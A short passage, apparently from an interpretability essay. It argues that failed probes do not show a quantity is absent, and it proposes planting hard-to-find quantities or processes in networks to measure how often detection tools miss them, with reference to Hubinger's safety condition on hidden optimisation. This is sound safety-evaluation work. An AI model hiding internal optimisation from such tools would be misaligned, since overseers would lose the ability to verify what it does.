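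A failed probe should count as a failure to find the quantity, not as evidence that the quantity is absent. Schut and colleagues say that their method may overlook concepts that AlphaZero stores non-linearly. Sometimes experimenters can prove that a quantity is absent, as with the number of active inputs in network 2. They can build such networks to measure how often a method reports something that isn't there.

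They can also plant a quantity or a process in a hard-to-find form and measure how often a method misses it. This miss rate matters most for Hubinger's safety condition, because a developer who finds no optimisation in a predictive model needs to know how often the same tools miss it in a network where someone has deliberately planted it.
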